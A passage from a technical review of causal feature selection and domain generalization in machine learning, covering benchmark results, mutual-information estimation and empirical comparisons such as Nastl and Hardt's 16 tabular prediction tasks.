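| Yahoo! R3, unshifted | 74.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 | 75.0 |
| PCIC, shifted | 65.2 | 65.3 | 67.8 | 68.2 |
| Coat, shifted | 57.2 | 56.8 | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| Coat, unshifted | 72.2 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 73.6 |

On Yahoo! R3, the base model loses 13.9 points under the shift and CaRR loses 12.5, so most of the loss remains. CaRR keeps almost all of its gain over the base model without the counterfactual term, which was supposed to separate causes from effects. The term adds 0.08 points of accuracy, less than the variation between runs, and about 0.4 points of AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen liked item above a disliked one. On Coat, CaRR improves accuracy without the shift but not with it.

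The PCIC gain looks larger, but the base model's accuracy is uncertain. Yang and colleagues report every result under two measures of the size of adversarial noise. The choice of measure should not affect ordinary accuracy when training includes no noise, yet the base model scores 65.2% under one and 66.2% under the other.

The only inputs for Yahoo! R3 and PCIC are the identities of the user and the item. Neither is an effect of the rating, so CaRR has no effects to discard in these data. Any improvement must come from something else, such as the label-dependent prior.

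The shift in Yahoo! R3 also violates the assumption of the theorem for shifted data, which is that p(z) and p(y|z) both stay the same. If they did, the frequency of each label would stay the same too. With adversarial training, the base model's AUC falls to 0.5, and its accuracy is 60% on unshifted data and 45% on shifted data. This suggests that the model predicts the same label for every case, and that this label's frequency drops from 60% to 45%. If so, no representation satisfies the assumption.

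In 2023, Yang and colleagues reported the same figures for CaRI, to four decimal places, on all three data sets, so the two papers provide only one set of results. The method shifts the representation differently in each paper, and it isn't clear which version produced the figures.

### Recovering a known abstraction

Simoes and colleagues tested the Causal Information Bottleneck on three small models where they could work out the correct abstraction, T*, for full control. They scored each learned abstraction T by H(T|T*) + H(T*|T), which is zero exactly when T and T* differ at most in the names of their values.

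In the first model, whether a number is odd or even determines Y, up to some noise, with no confounding. The method found the correct abstraction in every run. In the second model, Y depends on the sum of two binary variables, and a third variable influences both Y and one of those two variables. The method recovered the sum in 98% of runs.

In the third model, the mice have four possible mutations. Mutations 1 and 2 each raise body mass slightly and together raise it a lot. Mutation 3 weakens their joint effect, and mutation 4 has no effect. Strain affects body mass and the frequency of mutations 3 and 4. The correct abstraction has four values, one for each distinct effect on mass, and the method found it in 95% of runs.

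These experiments test the theorem that full control gives each causal class its own value, and show that the search usually finds this solution. The algorithm received the exact joint distribution and a valid set of variables to adjust for, so the experiments don't test the effect of sample size.

Simoes and colleagues report that an ordinary bottleneck failed to find the correct abstraction when there was confounding, and the mouse model illustrates how this can happen. Only 9% of mice have both mutations 1 and 2. Ignoring the protective effect of mutation 3 in these mice loses 0.055 bits of information about body mass, but it frees one of the abstraction's four values. Using that value to mark the mice with no mutations, 84% of which belong to the heavier strain, gains 0.062 bits. The ordinary bottleneck therefore ranks an abstraction that partly identifies the strain above one that describes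 all the mutations' effects.

### Bottlenecks with invariance, and features unrelated to the label

Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues tested their combination of compression and invariance on a set of small linear problems that other researchers had designed to compare invariance methods. In one problem, modelled on the cows and camels example, animal features determine the label and the background usually agrees with it. After the background changed, ERM and IRM made many errors, while the versions with a bottleneck made almost none. Their theorem covers this case because the invariant features are fully informative and the models are linear.

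Networks can also learn features unrelated to the label, as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues showed in *Feature Contamination* (2024). They first trained networks to reproduce the representations of a teacher network that performed well under distribution shift, but the students still performed poorly. They then analysed two-layer networks with ReLU units, which output zero unless their input is positive. A unit that responds mainly to one class learns mainly from that class's examples, so it picks up whatever features they share, including a background that appears just as often in the other class. Examples from the other class would cancel this out, but the unit is mostly inactive on them, so its output changes when the background does.

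Methods that look for spurious features by their relation to the label can miss a background of this kind. The background has zero mutual information with the label in every environment, so there is no unstable correlation to detect, but it can still disturb predictions after a shift.

### Estimating information in a network

Experiments with bottlenecks also depend on estimates of mutual information, which are often poor for neural networks. The plug-in estimate of Shamir and colleagues fails for continuous representations. With 500 points, each point normally has a unique code, so the code appears to determine the label. For a balanced binary label, the estimate is then 1 bit, even if the representation is pure noise.

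If a network computes a continuous representation Z from a continuous input X without adding noise, the information Z contains about X, I(X;Z), is usually infinite. Researchers obtain finite numbers by sorting the values of Z into bins, but the result depends on the choice of bins. For a Z spread evenly between 0 and 1 and fully determined by X, 8 equal bins give 3 bits and 1,024 give 10. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, concluded that the compression earlier studies had observed during training reflected clustering of the representations, not a fall in the true mutual information.

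Adding noise makes I(Z;X) finite but not easy to estimate. McAllester and Stratos proved in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) that no method valid for every distribution can certify, with high confidence, a lower bound on mutual information that grows faster than the logarithm of the sample size. This hardly affects I(Z;Y) for a binary label, which is at most 1 bit, but it can affect I(Z;X) for images, which may be much larger.

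Replacing the true probabilities with a model's predictions causes errors of its own. CaRI needs an upper bound on I(Z̄;Y), the information in the shifted representation, and uses

E[log p(y|z̄)] − E_y E_z̄[log p(y|z̄)]

The first average is over actual pairs of y and z̄, and the second treats the two as independent. The formula gives an upper bound on the mutual information if p(y|z̄) is the true conditional probability, but CaRI instead uses the predictor it trained on unshifted representations, so the bound can fail. If the representation in the running example is the colour and the shift swaps its two values, the true mutual information is still 0.531 bits, but the formula gives −1.27 bits.

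### Choosing the shift

In all these designs, the experimenters choose how much the relation between the label and the spurious feature changes. Ahuja and colleagues' anticausal test reverses the colour in 90% of cases, far above the 25% at which the causal rule becomes more accurate than the colour rule.

The causal graph doesn't determine which method does better either. In the confounded case with the largest samples, IRM outperforms ERM by 23 points on the digits but only matches it in the regressions.

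## Comparisons on real data

When an agency trains a model on one group of people and uses it on another, nobody has chosen the size of the shift, and experts may disagree about which features are causes. Tests on such data can show whether the assumptions of a theorem about causal features describe the shifts that occur in practice, but they can't prove or disprove the theorem itself.

### Sixteen prediction tasks

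Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, compared predictors built on causes with predictors built on every available feature. They used 16 classification tasks on tabular data about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Fourteen come from TableShift, a public benchmark of natural distribution shifts. Each task divides its data into domains, which correspond to environments. The models are trained on some domains and tested on one or more others.

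Nastl and Hardt sorted the features by hand, drawing on published research and, for the hospital data, on the advice of a medical practitioner:

- A causal feature almost certainly influences the target, and an influence in the other direction is hard to argue for.
- The arguably causal set contains the causal features, features that may both influence the target and respond to it, and features with a plausible but uncertain influence.
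- An anti-causal feature is almost certainly an effect of the target, and an influence in the other direction is hard to argue for.

One task is to predict whether an employed adult earns more than $56,000 a year. Age, sex, race and place of birth count as causal. Education, occupation and working hours count only as arguably causal, because income can also affect them. Enrolment in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, is anti-causal. Some features, such as marital status, fall into none of these groups.

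| Target | Domains differ in | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $56,000 | US region | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Unemployment | Education | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Voting in a presidential election | US region | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Diabetes | Race | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| High blood pressure | Body mass index | 18 | 14 | 5 |
| Death in hospital | Type of insurance | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |
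| Correct answer to an online exercise | School | 15 | 13 | 9 |

For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained boosted decision trees, several kinds of neural network and methods designed to be robust to distribution shifts. They tried 50 hyperparameter settings for each method and chose among them by accuracy on validation data from the training domains. They trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison and another 460,000 for the robustness checks.

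### Accuracy inside and outside the training domains

In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature had the highest accuracy both inside and outside the training domains, within the margin of error. Models that used the arguably causal features came next, ahead of those that used the causal features.

The causal claim would still have had support if accuracy had dropped less in the new domain with the causal features than with all features, but in 7 tasks it dropped significantly more. It dropped clearly less in only one task, death in hospital, where the model using the causal features predicted the more common label for everybody.

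In 7 of the 16 tasks, models built on causal features essentially always predicted the most common label. The accuracy of such a model is the frequency of that label, so its drop in accuracy in a new domain measures how much that frequency has changed, not whether a causal mechanism is stable.

A good causal predictor can lose accuracy even when the mechanism stays the same. Suppose the label is 1 in 60% of cases with C = 1 and in 5% of cases with C = 0. The best rule based on C is then right in 60% of cases with C = 1 and 95% of cases with C = 0. If cases with C = 1 rise from 10% to 50% of the population, the rule's accuracy falls from 91.5% to 77.5%, although P(Y|C) has not changed. Comparing predictors' drops in accuracy therefore gives weaker evidence about mechanisms than comparing their accuracies gives about which predictor to use.

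Five of the tasks include anti-causal features. Used alone, these features did no better than predicting the majority label inside the training domains, and in two tasks they did extremely badly outside those domains. Yet adding them to the causal or arguably causal features improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks. Their relation to the target must have been stable enough to help when combined with other features.

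Nastl and Hardt also trained five invariance-based methods, including IRM and its combination with an information bottleneck, on the full set of features. Only eight tasks had enough training domains for this, and none of the five methods beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features on any of them. Choosing settings by validation on the training domains may have hurt the five methods' performance, as in the regressions of Ahuja and colleagues, but there are few other ways to choose without labelled data from the new domain.

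Algorithms that infer causes from data were no more helpful. The procedure of Peters and colleagues returned causes in 1 of the 6 tasks where it could run. The classical PC algorithm returned causes in 4 of 14 tasks. These included high blood pressure as a cause of diabetes, although Nastl and Hardt had classed high blood pressure as an effect. Another algorithm, run on 1,000 examples, returned birth in South Dakota as the only cause of unemployment.

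### Could the sorting be wrong?

The hand-sorted lists surely contain mistakes, so Nastl and Hardt tested how much mistakes would affect the results. They removed the causal features one at a time and added single features to the arguably causal set. They also drew 500 random subsets of the features in each of 14 tasks. With one exception, no random subset and no reduced causal set significantly beat the full set in the new domain. The conclusions also held for balanced accuracy, which gives each label equal weight.

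The exception was the task of predicting whether a pupil answers an online exercise correctly. Accuracy in the new schools rose when the model did not use the skill that the exercise tests, such as rounding, as a feature. That skill is one of the clearest causes in the study, so this exception does not support causal selection either. The mix of skills differs greatly between the training and test schools. A possible explanation is that the model had seen too few examples of some skills, the problem Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues warned of in 2012.

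### What the results refute

For these data, the results refute the practical advice to keep only the features that experts regard as causes. They do not refute the theorem that a target's parents give the lowest worst-case error, and Nastl and Hardt do not claim that they do. The theorem allows arbitrarily large interventions, while each task involves one particular shift, which may be mild. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, causal features gave the best accuracy only when the shift was strong and affected only the anti-causal features.

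The theorem also requires all the target's causal parents, and the causal sets are certainly incomplete. A predictor of income without education or occupation is missing two of the main influences on income. The way the domains are defined makes this worse in some tasks. In the blood-pressure task, overweight and obese people form the test domain, but body mass index is not among the features, although Nastl and Hardt list obesity as a risk factor for high blood pressure. A cause of the target therefore changes between training and test but isn't among the model's inputs, so we can expect the relation between the remaining causes and the target to change too. The unemployment task has the same structure, with education as the missing cause.

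When a cause of the label is hidden, a feature that only reflects that cause can be a more stable predictor than the recorded causes. Suppose that the label Y copies a hidden cause H with 10% errors, and a recorded feature W copies H with 5% errors but does not influence Y. H is 1 for 30% of people in training and 60% in the new domain. A model restricted to recorded causes has no features to use, so it always predicts 0, which is right 66% of the time in training and 42% in the new domain. The rule "Y equals W" is right 86% of the time in both.

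Something like this probably happened in the real tasks. Marital status helped predict income in new regions, and Nastl and Hardt suggest that both reflect socio-economic status. The hospital's identity helped predict sepsis, perhaps because different hospitals serve patients with different risks.

They also give a simple theoretical reason for using every feature. They write that if all domains are positive reweightings of one another, the rule with the lowest classification error in one domain also has the lowest error in the others. This is true under covariate shift, where the weights depend only on the features, but it can fail if the weights also depend on the label. In the running example, the test distribution reweights the training distribution by 9 on cases where colour and label disagree and by 1/9 on the rest, which reverses the best rule.

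Nastl and Hardt name two medical cases where causal reasoning may help more. In the first, researchers built a model to find pneumonia patients at low enough risk to be treated at home. In the hospital data, patients with asthma died less often than others because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A model that learned this pattern would send them home without the treatment that had protected them. In the second, researchers trained models on intensive-care records from 2001 and 2002, and accuracy dropped significantly after the hospital changed its information system in 2008. Accuracy dropped much less when they first grouped the raw measurements into clinical concepts. Such concepts may reflect causes, but they may also have helped just by giving the same quantity the same name before and after the change.

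### Replies and follow-ups

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied to Nastl and Hardt in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* by examining the three tasks where using all features had the largest advantage: income, public health coverage and voting. Many features that Nastl and Hardt had called causal or arguably causal were among those whose relation to the target changed most between domains, including race and place of birth in the income task. For many of the non-causal features, the relation barely changed. A model that used all features could therefore rely on stable non-causal ones, while a model limited to causal features had to rely on unstable ones.

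Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the "causal" labels are wrong or there are unmeasured confounders. Nastl and Hardt raise another possibility in their discussion, that the causal relation itself may differ from place to place. For example, smaller classes improved results in Tennessee but much less so in California. If such variation is common, even a perfect list of causes would not be enough to ensure generalisation.

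The reply includes a small simulation, with data from the equation

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise

where x is the causal feature, r is a group of non-causal features and s is 1 in training. When s stays at 1, the model with all features wins. When s becomes −1, the causal model wins. If the features in r are independent of one another and of x, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the squared errors are easy to work out for unlimited data. The noise has a variance of 1, so the causal model's error is 1 + s²|b|² and the full model's is 1 + (1 − s)²|b|². The full model is better as long as s stays above one half, so the relation has to lose more than half its strength before dropping r pays off.

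If this formula is read as a structural equation, however, the features in r are causes of y, and changing s alters the equation for y itself. The simulation therefore shows the value of dropping unstable features, whether or not they are causes. This fits Machlanski and colleagues' broader argument that causal theory can't be reduced to a rule for selecting features. In practice, though, knowing which relations are causal gives little help to a user who can't tell in advance which are stable.

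*CAFE* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It uses causal guidance to construct new features from the original ones, and tests the method on US census data, predicting income and employment under several natural shifts, including training on 2014 and testing on 2018. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by 4.9 to 8.6% with the method's features and by 13.2 to 17.7% with the original ones. The comparison comes from the method's developers, and a relative drop can be small because a model was less accurate to begin with. The result doesn't contradict the findings from the 16 tasks, because the method constructs new features rather than simply restricting a model to causes.

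*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) studies linear regression with plenty of data from a source domain and a small labelled sample from the target domain. In its example, a doctor predicts skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms in a population with a different range of skin tones from the source population. One symptom looks different on different skin, and the doctor doesn't know whether the other does. The doctor can use the labelled cases from the new population to choose between a model that uses only the causes and one that adds the second symptom.

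The number of labels needed depends on the margin, meaning the difference in squared error between the candidates in the target domain. Kostin and colleagues prove that, apart from constants, a margin of log(number of candidates) divided by the number of labels is enough if the source data are plentiful and the shift in the features is not too large. Ordinary cross-validation may need a margin as large as the square root of that. With two candidates and 100 labels, these margins are 0.007 and 0.083. They also prove that no method can reliably succeed with a smaller margin than theirs, even with unlimited source data.

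Causal knowledge saves the most labels when the shift is large, because large shifts produce large margins. In the running example, the margin between the causal predictor and the predictor that uses both features as fitted in training is 0.40 when the colour's flip rate rises to 90%, but only 0.02 when it rises to 30%. At the rate that Kostin and colleagues prove, choosing between them would take about twenty times as many labels in the milder case.

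### Image benchmarks

An earlier comparison in image recognition was similarly disappointing. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) introduced DomainBed, a shared test for methods that learn from several domains and must predict in a new one. They used it to compare nine algorithms on seven data sets under three rules for choosing a model's settings. Carefully implemented ERM matched or beat the best published results across all the data sets. They argued that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete, because a researcher who tunes on the test domain uses information that a real user would not have.

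Differences between methods on such benchmarks can be smaller than differences between runs of the same method. One DomainBed task is to recognise animals photographed by automatic cameras at four locations. *Preserving Silent Features for Domain Generalization* (2024) lists an average accuracy of 53.0% for ERM and 50.5% for IRM, but its own attempt to reproduce the ERM result gave 48.6%. The two ERM figures differ by 4.4 percentage points, more than the 2.5 points between the listed ERM and IRM figures.

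It is still hard to choose settings for methods that correct a network's reliance on spurious cues. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that validation scores for corrected models significantly overestimated their test scores, and sometimes favoured the wrong settings. In all but one of its data sets, the groups that went against the spurious cue had only two examples each. A model that is right half the time on such a group has a 25% chance of getting both examples right, so a search through a hundred settings would find many that look perfect by luck.

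Results have not changed much since 2020. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) write in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* that methods based on aligned representations, invariant prediction or data augmentation still do not consistently outperform ERM when settings are chosen fairly. Methods that combine several networks, or average a network's weights over training, do beat ERM by a large margin, though neither technique tries to separate causes from effects.

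### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Vuong and colleagues offer an explanation for these failures. They look for a predictor that is optimal in every possible domain, and they separate what such a predictor must satisfy from what would guarantee success. Two conditions are necessary:

- The predictor is optimal in every training domain.
- Its representation keeps all the information that the input holds about the invariant features.

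Optimality in the training domains becomes sufficient when any one of three further conditions holds:

- The representation depends only on the invariant features.
- The training domains together cover every combination of causal and spurious factors.
- The predictor stays optimal under every change to the input that leaves the invariant features alone.

With only a few training domains, nobody can check the sufficient conditions, and methods that try to satisfy them may violate a necessary one. For example, a method may require the representation to have the same distribution in every domain. If 80% of the pictures in one domain show dogs but only 20% in another do, such a representation can't identify the dogs. Vuong and colleagues argue that ensembles succeed because they encourage a network to keep the information it needs. They propose an alignment method that also tries to preserve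 this information, and report that it did better than the alternatives in all their experiments.

Earlier tests had found failures of this kind. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, 2022) described algorithms whose representations were invariant across the training domains but not in unseen ones. In other cases, the representations became more invariant across all domains but less useful for prediction in the unseen ones.

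The explanation covers only some kinds of spurious feature. Vuong and colleagues assume a causal graph in which the label does not affect any part of the input and the invariant features are fully informative, in the sense used by Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues. The running example falls outside this case because colour adds information about the label beyond what the cause provides. Its training data contain every combination of cause and colour, and the colour rule makes the fewest errors in both training environments, but the rule fails when the association between colour and label reverses.

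### Can the benchmarks reveal a benefit?

Across many trained models, accuracy inside the training distribution and accuracy outside it often rise together, a pattern called accuracy on the line. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most of the popular benchmarks contain no shift that makes spurious features harmful, so they can't show the benefit of dropping those features. The pattern therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the way to get a robust model is to train the most accurate one.

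In the running example, a rule can follow the colour on a fraction of cases, chosen at random, and the cause on the others.

| Share of cases where the rule follows the colour | Training accuracy | Test accuracy, 20% flip rate | Test accuracy, 90% flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 50% | 82.5% | 77.5% | 42.5% |
| 100% | 90% | 80% | 10% |

When the flip rate at test is 20%, training and test accuracy rise together, and a method that ignores the colour scores lowest on both. The two accuracies move in opposite directions at a flip rate of 90%. The relation changes sign at 25%, above which the causal rule is more accurate. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, derived a similar condition, that the spurious correlation must reverse in the new domain or its signal must become weak enough relative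 to the noise.

Salaudeen and colleagues found accuracy on the line in most of the leading benchmarks. A later version of *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* lists the few suitable data sets and suggests building new ones around natural interventions such as a pandemic.

The pattern is good evidence against a benchmark only if the tested models differ in how much they use the spurious feature. If every model ignored the colour and they differed only in how often they misread the digit, each would have equal training and test accuracy however the colour changed. The benchmark would then look unsuitable even at a flip rate of 90%. This is a minor concern for ordinary networks, which tend to use such cues.

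A more serious limit is that the suitable benchmarks were selected to contain a shift that reduces the accuracy of methods that rely on spurious features. They can therefore show whether a method has stopped using those features, but not how often doing so would help in practice. The 16 tabular tasks give some evidence on this, and it did not help under the shifts they contain.

An average over a whole test set may hide cases where spurious features do harm. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) gives an example with coloured digits, in which the median accuracy across domains hid the usual failure in the domain with reversed colour. When another domain with reversed colour was available, the worst accuracy was much closer to the median.

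In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for such cases. Their method, OODSelect, selects examples on which models with higher training-distribution accuracy do worse. In some benchmarks, it found subsets containing more than half of the test examples.

The size of such a subset is weaker evidence than it seems, because a search can find a large one without any shift. If we remove from the running example's training distribution the cases where the colour matches the label but the cause doesn't, 77.5% of the cases remain. The causal rule is right on 97% of these and the colour rule on 87%, although the colour rule is more accurate on the full distribution. The stronger evidence is that the subsets Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found are semantically coherent, meaning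 that their examples share recognisable content. A user could therefore meet a whole population that resembles such a subset, where the model with the best average score would be the wrong choice.
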